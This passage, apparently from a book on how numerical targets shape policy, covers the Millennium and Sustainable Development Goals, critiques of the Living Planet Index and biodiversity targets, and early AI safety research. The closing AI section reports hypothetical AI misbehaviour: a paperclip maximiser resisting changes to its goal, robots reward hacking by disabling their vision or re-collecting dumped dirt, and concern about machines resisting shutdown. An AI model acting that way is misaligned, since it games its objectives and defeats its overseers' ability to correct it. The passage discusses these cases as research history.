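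The Declaration called for halving poverty and hunger by 2015 but did not set a starting year, so the experts also had to choose one. They chose 1990, partly because the conferences had used that year and partly because such large reductions seemed unrealistic in only fifteen years. Progress made in the decade before the goals were written therefore counted towards them.

Governments had already made the hunger target easier. In 1996 they had promised to halve the number of hungry people, but in the Declaration they promised to halve the proportion. The population of developing countries grew by nearly half between 1990 and 2015, so halving the proportion meant reducing the number by only about a quarter.

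### How reproductive health was lost and restored

The donors' list of 1996 had included access to reproductive health services for everyone by 2015. This promise was missing from the report that John Ruggie, another of Annan's advisers, drafted in early 2000 and that became the basis for the Declaration. Hulme attributes the omission to an alliance of the Vatican, conservative Christian groups from the United States and a few Islamic governments, led by Sudan. These governments belonged to the G77, the UN's bloc of developing countries, which avoided positions that would offend its most conservative members. Annan would not risk presenting a document that the bloc might reject. The draft also left out maternal deaths, because opponents suspected that a goal to reduce them would be a covert way to promote reproductive rights. Health agencies and women's groups were able to restore the goal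 on maternal deaths that summer, apparently because reproductive health stayed out.

Vandemoortele disputes Hulme's claim that reproductive health disappeared while officials were finalising the goals. He points out that the Declaration never mentioned it, so his group had nothing to remove. Both men can be right about the main point, because the decisive negotiations took place in 2000, before the group met.

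Measurability had little to do with those negotiations. Governments dropped contraceptive use, which household surveys had measured fairly well in dozens of poor countries for years, and kept maternal mortality, which few of those countries tracked reliably.

Steven Sinding, who led an international federation of family planning groups, described the result in 2004: "If you're not an MDG, you're not on the agenda." The UN's population agency and others lobbied to reverse the omission, and in 2005 governments added universal access to reproductive health as a target, despite opposition from President George W. Bush's administration. The indicators, which included contraceptive use and births to teenagers, followed in 2007, leaving only eight years until the 2015 deadline.

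### The Power of Numbers project

*The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) summarises eleven case studies of how the goals affected development policy. The cases covered income poverty, employment, hunger, education, gender equality, child health, maternal health, global diseases, slums, water and the goal for rich countries. For each one, researchers asked where the target came from, how it affected spending and debate, and whether a different indicator would have worked better. They looked at whether the target gave governments and donors a reason to change what they did, and whether it changed what people understood a word such as "equality" to mean. They judged both effects against principles of human rights and human development.

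In the maternal health case, Yamin and Boulanger criticise the main indicator, the maternal mortality ratio:

maternal mortality ratio = (maternal deaths ÷ live births) × 100,000

This ratio does not take account of how many children women have. Suppose a region has 100,000 births a year and 500 women die, giving a ratio of 500. If contraception prevents a quarter of the pregnancies, and those would have been as dangerous as the rest, 375 women will die among 75,000 births. The ratio will still be 500, although 125 fewer women die each year. If better midwifery saved the same 125 women without changing the number of births, the ratio would fall to 375. (Goodhart's law does not explain this fault, because the ratio had never tracked the benefit of fewer pregnancies.)

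The ratio was also very uncertain where it mattered most. One set of estimates for Afghanistan put it at 1,261 in 1990 (range 491 to 1,703) and 1,575 in 2008 (range 594 to 3,396), so nobody could tell from these figures whether childbirth there had become safer. The second indicator, the share of births with a skilled attendant, was easier to measure and showed large inequalities. Across 54 countries, attendants were present at 84% of births among the richest fifth of the population and 32% among the poorest fifth.

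Aid for reproductive health care, which consisted largely of services around pregnancy and childbirth, rose from $305 million in 2003 to $863 million in 2010. Family planning did much worse. In central and western Africa, the unmet need for it was almost the same in 2010 as in 1990. Yamin and Boulanger partly blame the goals, but also describe how the Bush administration withdrew money from the UN's population agency and from groups that provided abortion counselling. The administration would probably have done so whatever the goals included.

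Sen and Mukherjee reached a harsher conclusion about the gender goal. They found that it sidelined all but one of the points in the Beijing platform, and that equal schooling came to stand for equality in general. The school target compares girls with boys, so a country where 40% of each go to school has achieved parity. Women's share of paid jobs outside farming and of seats in parliament appeared only as additional indicators.

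Some targets attracted much more money than others. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues compare aid before the goals with aid near the end of the period.

| Aid from donor governments, yearly average | 1995–2000 | 2007–2011 | Change in share of aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | $0.41 billion | $5.72 billion | 1% to 7% |
| Education | $3.65 billion | $9.62 billion | 10% to 12% |
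| Water and sanitation | $3.56 billion | $5.88 billion | 10% to 7% |
| Agriculture | $2.76 billion | $4.58 billion | 7% to 5% |

All four amounts grew because total aid grew, but the shares for water and agriculture fell, even though the goals included targets for clean water and hunger. Hunger became a priority only after food prices rose sharply in 2008. HIV is the clearest success, but Nicoli Nattrass, who wrote the HIV case study, thinks the AIDS movement helped the goal more than it benefited from it. Activists had already begun to raise money and demand cheaper drugs, and the head of the UN's AIDS agency made sure the goals included the disease.

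The project provides strong evidence of what the list omitted, but weaker evidence that the omissions caused neglect. Donors might have ignored the Beijing platform just as thoroughly without the goals, and the project's case studies could not rule this out. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues accept that the goals made poverty a higher priority.

### Did the goals speed anything up?

The share of people in developing countries who lived in extreme poverty fell from nearly half in 1990 to about 14% in 2015, well beyond the target, while the maternal mortality ratio fell by about 44%, short of the 75% target. Neither figure measures what the goals achieved. China's growth, which began long before 2000, accounts for much of the fall in poverty. To judge the goals, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them.

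Two invented countries show how misleading a target can be as a test. Both had to cut their child death rate by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015. In country A, the rate fell by 1% a year until 2000 and by 4% a year afterwards. In country B, it fell by 4.5% a year throughout.

| Child deaths per 1,000 births | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 200 | 60 |
| Target for 2015 | 67 | 20 |
| Actual figure in 2015 | 98 | 19 |
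| 2015 figure if the pre-2000 trend had continued | 156 | 19 |

Country A missed its target even though it had 58 fewer deaths per 1,000 births than its earlier trend predicted, while Country B met its target by continuing its earlier trend.

In *Change of Pace*, McArthur and Rasmussen (2017) measured how fast countries had been improving on each indicator before the goals, projected that rate forward, and compared the projection with what happened. They estimate that faster progress saved at least 21 million lives by 2015, and perhaps 30 million, depending on the method. The total covers prevented deaths of young children and mothers, and prevented deaths from AIDS and tuberculosis.

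Child mortality improved most clearly. In low-income countries and in sub-Saharan Africa, the average yearly rate of decline rose by more than two percentage points. HIV treatment spread quickly almost everywhere, and more children finished primary school. Progress on hunger sped up on average, though not in many of the most populous countries. Access to water and sanitation mostly followed its earlier trend, and many countries lost forest. In Latin America, progress on child mortality, water and sanitation slowed, although the region had started from a much better position.

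These results make it hard to argue that all the progress merely continued earlier trends, or that it happened only in China and India, but they don't show that the goals caused it. During the same years, African economies grew faster, countries received debt relief, new funds paid for vaccines and AIDS treatment, and the price of a year's HIV drugs fell from about $10,000 to around $100. McArthur discloses that he had managed the UN project that advised on how to meet the goals.

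Howard Friedman of Columbia University was more sceptical in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals*. He looked for when each indicator's trend changed and checked whether that was before or after 2001. He found no general acceleration after the goals, and many indicators had started to improve faster before them. This check is useful because someone who simply compares the 1990s with the 2000s can credit the goals with a change that began in 1997. But Friedman's data ended well before 2015, and many of the largest gains in Africa came late. The goals probably helped most with health, where donors could pay for vaccines, bed nets and drugs. There is little sign that they changed the pace of progress on water or the environment.

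### Seventeen goals and 169 targets

Governments took the complaints about omissions seriously when they negotiated the Sustainable Development Goals, which they adopted in September 2015. The new goals apply to rich countries as well as poor ones and cover inequality, decent work, access to justice and violence against women. They also call for universal access to sexual and reproductive health care, and mention reproductive rights. Vandemoortele had warned in 2011 that adding every worthy concern would make the list incomprehensible to the politicians, teachers and journalists it was meant for.

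The United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) gives the latest official figures. Enough data exist to assess 139 of the 169 targets. Of these, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly, and 15% have fallen below their 2015 level. None of the gender equality targets is on track, and maternal mortality is nearly three times the global target. In a separate count, the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network, expects the world to reach only 16% of the targets by 2030, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026). The UN's 36% includes targets on which progress is only moderate.

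The goal was to end extreme poverty, but it has fallen by just three percentage points since 2015, to 10%, and will still be about 9% in 2030, as Shang Xuqian reported for Xinhua (2026). Other results are better. Nearly a billion people have gained safe drinking water, 134 countries have met the target for child mortality, and new HIV infections have fallen by about 30%.

A pandemic, several wars and rising debts have set poor countries back since 2015. Aid fell by a record 23% in 2025, and the United States now actively opposes the goals. Countries would have faced the same problems with a shorter list, so it would be wrong to blame the list's length for the slow progress. Researchers also know no more about what would have happened otherwise than they did for the earlier goals.

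The clearest gain from refusing to narrow the goals has been better data. In the mid-2010s, data were missing for half of the indicators, but nearly all of them now have data. Langford and Winkler, who wrote the water case for the Power of Numbers project, had argued that officials should not exclude a problem for lack of data, because neglected problems are often those nobody has counted. The new goals support their argument. Campaigners against violence also no longer have to argue that it is a development issue.

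The main loss has been in priorities, because with 169 targets a finance minister can cut almost any programme and still name several targets that the budget supports. In 2022 Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies and found that the goals had changed how governments and organisations talked much more than they had changed laws or budgets. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in 2013, which was to keep numerical goals for drawing attention to urgent problems and set out the wider agenda in words, including the legal and political changes that cannot sensibly be counted. Governments did write a long declaration to accompany the new goals, but the UN still judges progress each year by the percentage of targets on track.

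## Biodiversity indices and the search for one target, 2002 to 2026

At the 1992 Rio conference, governments also signed the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty to conserve the variety of life. They have since tried to carry it out with one vague target, then 20 more specific ones, and now 23. In 2020 a group of scientists suggested making a single number the main target, modelled on the two-degree limit on global warming.

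Biodiversity has no natural unit of measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted, but extra herons in Norway do not make up for the loss of a frog species in Ecuador. Biologists can measure the number of species, the number of individuals in each species, the genetic differences among those individuals, and the extent and condition of ecosystems, all of which vary from place to place.

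Different measures of biodiversity can give conflicting results, as they do for the American bison. Hunters reduced the species from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand by about 1890, and several hundred thousand are alive today. A count of species would show no change, because the bison never died out, while a count of animals since 1890 would show a large recovery. But today's bison descend from a few survivors, and many carry some cattle genes. Most live on commercial ranches, the species is missing from nearly all its former range, and farmers have ploughed up much of the prairie it grazed.

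### The 2010 target and the Aichi targets

In 2002 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity promised to significantly reduce the rate of biodiversity loss by 2010. They did not say which rate or how large a reduction would be significant. In 2010 Stuart Butchart and colleagues assembled 31 indicators and found that most measures of the state of nature were still declining, with no clear slowdown, while the pressures on it were growing.

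That year governments adopted twenty new targets, named after Aichi, the Japanese prefecture where they met. They pledged, among other things, to at least halve the loss of natural habitats, prevent the extinction of known threatened species, and conserve 17% of the land and 10% of the sea by 2020. The United Nations' final assessment found that governments had fully met none of the twenty targets and partly met six. Of the 60 elements into which the assessment divided the targets, governments had achieved seven.

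Governments came closest on area. By 2021, protected and conserved areas covered about 17% of the land and nearly 8% of the sea. The same target also required these areas to be well managed, connected and representative of different ecosystems, but governments had much less to report on those requirements.

### The Living Planet Index, step by step

Governments used the Living Planet Index as one of their indicators for both sets of targets. The conservation charity WWF conceived the index in 1997 to tell the public about trends in nature, according to *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, by McRae, Cornford and colleagues. The Zoological Society of London and WWF manage it together and publish a new edition every two years.

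Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024), in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, set out the method, which has five main steps.

1. Researchers collect repeated counts of wild vertebrates from journals, databases and government reports. Each series covers one population, meaning one species in one place.
2. They estimate the missing years. If a series has six or more records they usually fit a curve, and otherwise they assume a steady rate of change between records.
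3. For each population they calculate the yearly change, d = log₁₀(number this year ÷ number last year). They cap it at a tenfold rise or fall.
4. They average d across the populations of each species, and then across the species in each broad group, such as birds, within each region of the world. They weight the groups and regions by how many species each is thought to contain, and give land, fresh water and sea equal weight.
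5. They set the index at 1 in 1970 and multiply it each year by 10 to the power of the average d.

Averaging logarithms produces a geometric mean. For two populations, this is the square root of the product of their ratios. Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho (2022), in *The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance*, give a simple example. Two populations start with 100 animals each. One falls to 10, which is 0.1 times its starting size, and the other rises to 190, or 1.9 times. There are still 200 animals, but

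√(0.1 × 1.9) = √0.19 ≈ 0.44

and an index of 0.44 reads as a 56% fall. The table adds three more of their examples, all starting with two populations of 100.

| Final sizes | Change in total animals | Change in index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 190 | none | −56% |
| 50 and 150 | none | −13% |
| 50 and 200 | +25% | none |
| 10 and 1,000 | +405% | none |

The geometric mean is still a reasonable choice, because populations grow and shrink by multiplication. A herd that halves and then doubles is back where it started. Leung, an ecologist whose criticism of the index had prompted the comment, agreed that the index does not measure the number of animals, but pointed out that a simple total has a worse fault. The total would stay the same if one species doubled while another of equal size died out, a change few conservationists would consider stable.

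The index can also understate a loss. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022, updated October 2026) compares two populations of black rhino. Between 1980 and 2017, Tanzania's fell from 3,795 animals to 160, while Botswana's rose from 30 to 50. Their combined total fell by about 95%, but the geometric mean of the two populations fell by only about three-quarters.

### What a 73% decline means

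The newest edition appeared in October 2026. According to ZSL's *Living Planet Index*, it covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species and shows an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022, or about 2.5% a year. The average decline was 85% for freshwater populations, 80% in Africa, and 95% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Newspapers have repeatedly reported such figures as the share of the world's wildlife that has been lost. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains that the figure does not measure the share of animals, populations or species that have disappeared, or the share that are declining. Half of the populations shrank, 43% grew and 7% were stable. The average decline is so large because declines tend to be steeper than increases, and because many of them are in heavily weighted groups, such as Latin American reptiles and amphibians. The index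 leaves out insects, plants and fungi.

Readers cannot compare one edition with the next either. The reported decline was 69% in 2022 and 73% in both 2024 and 2026, but almost none of that four-point change came from population declines between the 2022 and 2024 editions. Each time researchers add populations to the data, the whole trend line back to 1970 changes. In 2024 they also excluded species living outside their native range.

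### How much of the decline comes from the method

Leung had made that earlier criticism with Hargreaves and other colleagues in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (2020). They tested whether the average decline reflected widespread losses or severe losses in a few populations. When they removed the 354 fastest-declining populations out of 14,700, or 2.4%, a decline of more than 50% became slight growth. But removing only one extreme skews the result, and removing the fastest-growing 2.4% instead deepened the decline to 71%. They therefore also built a statistical model that separated extreme populations in both directions from typical ones, and found no average global trend among the remaining 98.6%. Some groups still declined strongly, most clearly birds and freshwater mammals in the Indo-Pacific region. One of the researchers, Robin Freeman, works on the index.

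Buschke, Hagan and colleagues (2021), in *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index*, tested how ordinary population fluctuations affect the index. They kept the first and last count of every population and shuffled the order of the changes in between, a hundred times. This should have left an index of overall change about the same, but its final value averaged 0.46, compared with 0.36 for the real order, mainly because the curve fitted in the second step is inaccurate at the ends of an irregular series. They still concluded that the decline was substantial, since random fluctuation alone could explain only a small part of it.

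Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024) made the most detailed criticism in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, after going through the index's computer code. They defended the geometric mean but objected to how the index treats zeros. Zero has no logarithm, so if a series contains one, the code adds 1% of the population's average size to every count. A population that disappears from the record then seems to shrink about a hundredfold. Researchers seldom start counting where there are no animals, so more series end with a zero than begin with one, and the exaggerated declines outweigh the exaggerated increases.

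Counting errors in short series also push the index down. Suppose two surveys cover a population that always has three animals. One counts three and then five, and the other counts three and then one. The errors are the same size, but the geometric mean of the two changes, √(5/3 × 1/3), is about 0.75, so the index falls by a quarter even though the population hasn't changed.

The weights also have a large effect. In *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (2017), McRae, Deinet and Freeman, three of the scientists who run the index, reported the effect of introducing them. The table shows their result beside the others. The rows use different editions and periods, so figures can be compared only within a row.

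| Change to the method | Decline before | Decline after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the 2.4% fastest-declining populations | over 50% | slight growth | Leung and colleagues |
| Shuffle the order of yearly changes | 64% | 54% | Buschke and colleagues |
| Remove zeros | 67% | 48% | Toszogyova and colleagues |
| Remove series shorter than ten years | 73% | 40% | Our World in Data, from the index's own 2026 tests |
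| Weight by number of species | 20% | 58% | McRae and colleagues |

McRae, Marconi and colleagues, who run the index, answered the 2024 criticism in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation* (2025). They said their critics had switched off the tenfold cap, which made the effect of the critics' changes look larger. They also argued that some zeros are real local extinctions, which a wildlife index should not ignore. Their main objection was that the critics' preferred method, which drops zeros and sparse series, discards 79% of the land populations in the American tropics but only 18% of those in Europe and northern Asia. The index would then depend much more on the places where wildlife has recently done best. Restarting the index in 1980, 1990 or 2000 gave nearly the same yearly decline, so the sparse data of the 1970s do not explain the trend.

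McRae and colleagues added that nobody knows the true trend, so nobody can show that the index exaggerates it. This is correct, but it also means that nobody can confirm the 73%. For example, the weights correct for the many European and North American birds in the database, but they make a small number of tropical series stand for thousands of unmonitored species.

The evidence for some decline is stronger than the evidence for the size of the decline in the Living Planet Index. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) notes that measures of extinction risk and ecosystem intactness also show losses. Toszogyova and colleagues warned that their corrected index might still be too optimistic, because many habitats became farmland before anyone counted the animals there. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026), in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, call the Living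 Planet Index inappropriate and misleading, and expect it to harm conservation work on the ground.

Disputes over method become more serious when a government turns an index into a target. England has done this with a similar index that also includes insects and plants. By law the government must stop the decline in species abundance and later increase abundance by 10%. McRae and colleagues point out that either large recoveries in a few species or small recoveries in many could meet such a target. A large recovery might take few animals. If both rhino populations carried equal weight, 20 more rhinos in Botswana would have raised the geometric mean as much as 2,530 more in Tanzania.

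### Twenty extinctions a year

After the failure of the Aichi targets, some scientists thought that governments needed one number that anybody could understand. In June 2020 Mark Rounsevell and five colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments keep extinctions below 20 a year for the next century, across all major groups of species. One of the five was Georgina Mace, who had earlier secured ZSL's support for the Living Planet Index. The calculation is short:

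10 extinctions per million species-years × 2 million described species = 20 extinctions a year

A species-year is one species existing for one year, so ten extinctions per million species-years means that ten out of every million species die out each year. Estimates of the natural rate range from about 0.1 to 2, so the limit would have allowed extinctions at several times that rate.

Extinction has advantages as a target because it is permanent, people already care about it, and it applies to a beetle as much as to a tiger. But extinctions are very hard to count. Biologists have recorded only about 900 since 1500, or roughly two a year, which would make governments appear to be meeting the target comfortably already. However, biologists have assessed the extinction risk of fewer than a tenth of described species, and they often wait decades before declaring one extinct, so measuring progress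 would have depended on models. The limit would also rise to 30 a year if taxonomists described another million species, even if nature had not improved.

Rounsevell and his colleagues accepted that extinctions cover only part of biodiversity, but saw the number as a headline target that would draw attention, with other goals beneath it. Andy Purvis, of the Natural History Museum in London, replied that a single overriding target would be bad for both nature and people. People depend mostly on common species and working ecosystems, such as the insects that pollinate crops and the wetlands that hold back floods. Both can deteriorate badly without a single extinction. A government trying to prevent as many extinctions as possible would spend its money where many rare species live in a small area, and might neglect most of its own countryside.

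In 2020, the geneticist Sean Hoban and colleagues raised a related objection, arguing that the draft global goals paid too little attention to genetic variety, which a species can lose long before it dies out. They wanted governments to report how many populations have an effective size above 500, because smaller populations gradually lose the variation they need to adapt to new diseases or a warmer climate. Effective size reflects how many animals or plants contribute to the next generation, and is often about a tenth of the number of adults.

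Scientists could convert the two-degree limit into a carbon budget because a tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect wherever it is emitted. They could not divide twenty extinctions among governments in the same way, since most of the species at risk live in a few tropical countries, while much of the demand for timber, beef and palm oil comes from elsewhere.

### How 30% became the headline

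In December 2022, governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which set four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. The first goal includes a tenfold cut in the extinction rate, but governments did not rank it above the other goals. One of the headline indicators, which governments are expected to report, is the share of populations with an effective size above 500.

The framework is less specific about abundance. Its first goal also calls for native wild species to reach "healthy and resilient levels", but as McRae and colleagues observe, it gives no number, and there is no headline indicator for abundance. A technical workshop before the conference had supported the Living Planet Index but decided it needed more work. Most countries lack the data or staff to calculate their own version, so the index remains an optional indicator.

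Under the third target, which campaigners call "30 by 30", governments are to conserve at least 30% of the land and 30% of the sea by 2030. It has overshadowed the other 22. Having a number cannot be the whole reason, because few people outside the negotiations have heard of the targets to halve the risk from pesticides and cut harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion a year.

The area pledge had a head start because governments had already accepted targets of 17% and 10% at Aichi. Officials could also follow progress on a map. In 2019 the biologist Eric Dinerstein and colleagues published a plan to protect 30% of the land by 2030, and wealthy donors paid for a campaign. More than a hundred countries had joined a coalition for the pledge before the Montreal conference began. A minister can also announce a national park without upsetting most farmers, which is rarely true of cutting farm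 subsidies.

Press coverage of the next big conference, held in Yerevan in October 2026, shows the result. Governments met to review progress on the whole framework, but the headline of EcoPortal's *El PNUMA destaca que los países evalúan en la COP17 su avance* (2026) mentioned only progress towards protecting 30% of the planet. In *COP17*, O'Donnell (2026) described new national biodiversity plans as a sign of ambition "on the road to 30x30", but his emphasis is less surprising because he directs Campaign for Nature, which promotes the pledge.

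### Area and quality

Under the target, governments have to protect 30% of the land and sea, but they also have to manage those areas effectively, connect them, represent different ecosystems and respect the rights of Indigenous peoples, some of whom feared that the pledge would be used to evict them. In 2024, by the United Nations' official count, 17.6% of the land and 8.4% of the sea were protected or conserved. To reach 30%, governments would have to add an area of land about the size of Brazil and Australia combined, and an area of sea larger than the Indian Ocean. Only 8.5% of the land was both protected and connected, and officials had assessed the quality of management on less than 5%.

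A percentage target gives governments a reason to protect land that nobody else wants. In 2009 Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff studied 147 countries and found that most had placed their protected areas disproportionately on high, steep or remote land. Much of it would probably have stayed wild anyway. At sea, protected status can provide very little protection. Manuel Dureuil and colleagues reported in 2018 that commercial trawlers worked in 59% of 727 protected areas in European waters, and that trawling was at least 1.4 times as intense inside these areas as outside.

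To find out whether protection makes a difference, researchers have to compare protected places with similar unprotected ones. Jonas Geldmann and colleagues did this in 2019 for 12,315 protected areas in 152 countries, measuring human pressure by the spread of cropland, population and lights at night. They found that protection had not reduced this pressure on average over 15 years.

Hannah Wauchope and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2022, when they compared about 27,000 waterbird populations before and after the creation of 1,506 protected areas, and with similar populations elsewhere. Protection had mixed effects overall, but birds did better where staff managed the site for them, for example by controlling water levels. Such management often requires a legal boundary first, so the 30% pledge may still be worth having. But paying for wardens and water pumps doesn't raise the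 percentage of area protected, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that governments judged by area will neglect this work.

Even well-run reserves deal with only some of the threats to wildlife. They can reduce habitat loss and hunting, fishing and other exploitation, but they cannot keep out a warmer climate or a fungus that kills frogs. The 2026 study *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* used data on 1,740 threatened vertebrate populations to estimate the effect of removing particular threats. Ending exploitation would help most, followed by ending habitat loss. Removing all the threats would reverse the declines, but removing any one would not.

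The first global review found that the world is off track to meet the 23 targets by 2030 (CBD Secretariat, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026). Varshney remarked in *CBD COP17* (2026) that countries are better at setting targets than at meeting them. Governments responded with the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities that includes reducing harmful subsidies, giving developing countries more money and aligning national budgets with the framework. Astrid Schomaker, head of the convention's secretariat, said that "we cannot protect nature while continuing to finance its destruction." Governments will hold the second global review in 2030, when the targets are due.

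## AI safety and AI fairness become testable research problems, 2000 to 2020

Conservationists could count animals, but the first people to write at length about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) had no data and hardly any experiments, because they were worried about machines that did not exist yet. People worried about AI and racial injustice already had software to study, because American courts were using it to predict who would commit another crime. In May and June 2016, within a month of each other, both concerns became problems that a researcher could test on a computer.

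### Machines with the wrong goals

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky considered machines that could plan in the real world and then improve themselves, perhaps very quickly and far beyond the human level. He worked for a small American non-profit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and thought humanity's future depended on whether such machines were "Friendly", meaning that they helped people and did not harm them. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on a machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail as the machine improved.

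Yudkowsky did not define friendliness exactly, and expected twenty futurists to give twenty different answers. His rough summary included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". In one scenario he discussed, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and it turns the solar system into a computer to do so, killing everyone. Yudkowsky drew some hope from this story because everyone who hears it knows at once that the AI has done the wrong thing. He reasoned that an AI that fully understood such judgements might avoid the mistake.

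Two years later, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He described a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and has only one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change this goal, since a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips, and it would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also worried about a subtler failure, in which a machine creates a world that looks desirable today but has permanently lost something essential to human life. He still thought people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

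This concern was enormous but already narrow in one way, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom placed most of the danger in the goals of a single machine and paid less attention to the companies, governments and markets around it.

A conference held in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, produced a broader agenda. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set it out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted economists to study which jobs AI would replace, whether the resulting inequality would follow lines of race, class and gender, and whether national income per person would still be a useful measure of welfare. They wanted lawyers to work out who is liable for a self-driving car. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American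 roads, they wrote, manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved. The agenda also covered privacy and autonomous weapons.

The technical part of the agenda distinguished building a system correctly from building the correct system. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible can meet this requirement perfectly by emptying its container onto the floor and collecting the same dirt again. For the longer term, Russell and colleagues wanted research on machines that would not resist being switched off.

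### How AI research came to run on scores

Anyone who wanted mainstream AI researchers to take up this agenda had to deal with how those researchers judged one another's work. Since the late 1980s, researchers had relied more and more on shared datasets and scores, at first because they had lost their funders' trust.

Between 1975 and 1986, the American government paid for no research on speech recognition or machine translation. The linguist Mark Liberman attributes this to John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs. A committee that Pierce led had criticised machine translation in 1966, and three years later he compared people who worked on speech recognition to "mad inventors" who spent a great deal of money and learned nothing certain. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the military research agency DARPA, got the funding restarted in 1986 under a new arrangement in which every team worked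 on the same task with the same data and a neutral government agency scored the results.

This became known as the common task framework. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how the framework replaced the grand claims of early AI with concrete problems, usually ones where a program learns from examples with known answers. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the first widely used benchmarks date from the same period. One was TIMIT, which contains recordings of 630 Americans reading ten sentences each.

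Liberman's explanation for Wayne's success fits Porter's account of why distrusted professions turn to numbers. An official could not easily tell a good speech researcher from a persuasive one, but could show a sponsor a chart of error rates falling every year. The researchers disliked the arrangement at first, and one complained that it was like being back in first grade. Teams that had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and others joined without funding.

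Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered DARPA's earlier funding as "patient money". The agency had asked for no particular results, and people judged a demonstration by whether any machine had done such a thing before. One researcher recalled that Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, wanted to see metrics every year. Some regretted the change because ideas lost their funding if they did not score well right away. Until about 2011, these ideas included neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting millions of numerical connections.

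A benchmark then revived interest in neural networks. The ImageNet competition asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and in 2012 a neural network got about 15% wrong while the next best entry got 26% wrong. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls ImageNet inseparable from the rise of **deep learning**, the use of large neural networks with many layers. Benchmark scores had earlier drawn support away from the method that now dominates AI, but the 2012 results quickly convinced researchers of its value.

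Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that the field has since become too uniform. Researchers who must beat the top score to publish in the best venues will sensibly improve a method that already works. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists several once-popular methods that faded quickly after about 2014. It notes that Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, which reliably scores higher with more data and computing power.

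### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In 2016 many AI researchers did not want to discuss superintelligence. Conn (2016) recalls in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, that speakers at four White House symposia that summer kept insisting talks should cover only short-term issues.

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley presented a version of AI safety that looked like ordinary machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covered only accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It described five problems, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and proposed experiments that researchers could start immediately.

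| Problem | How the robot could go wrong | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Move a block through a room full of vases, with a new layout each time |
| Reward hacking | It earns points for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision | Let a program distort its own perceptions, and try to train it not to |
| Scalable oversight | Nobody has time to check every item, so it throws away somebody's phone | Learn a video game from only a few reports of the true score |
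| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket | Build toy worlds with disasters that a careful program could predict |
| Distributional shift | It learned to clean factories and uses harsh chemicals in an office | Train a speech recogniser that can tell when an accent is confusing it |

Amodei and colleagues focused on concrete problems mainly because accidents could be discussed without extreme scenarios, which tended to produce speculation without precision. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post announcing the work, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues also expected the five problems to become more serious as AI systems became more capable and independent. They therefore thought that work on small accidents should help prevent large ones, whose likelihood they found harder to judge.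 Chadwick had made a similar assumption that work on drains would bring wider benefits.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses Goodhart's law and gives its own example. A robot's success at cleaning may normally be proportional to how much bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows how hard it was to turn even a small part of the concern, side effects, into a quantity. The simplest idea is to penalise a robot for any difference between a room's current state and its starting state. But the robot would then try to prevent all other changes too, including those made by people. A better idea is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This fails when the robot is carrying something heavy, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it.

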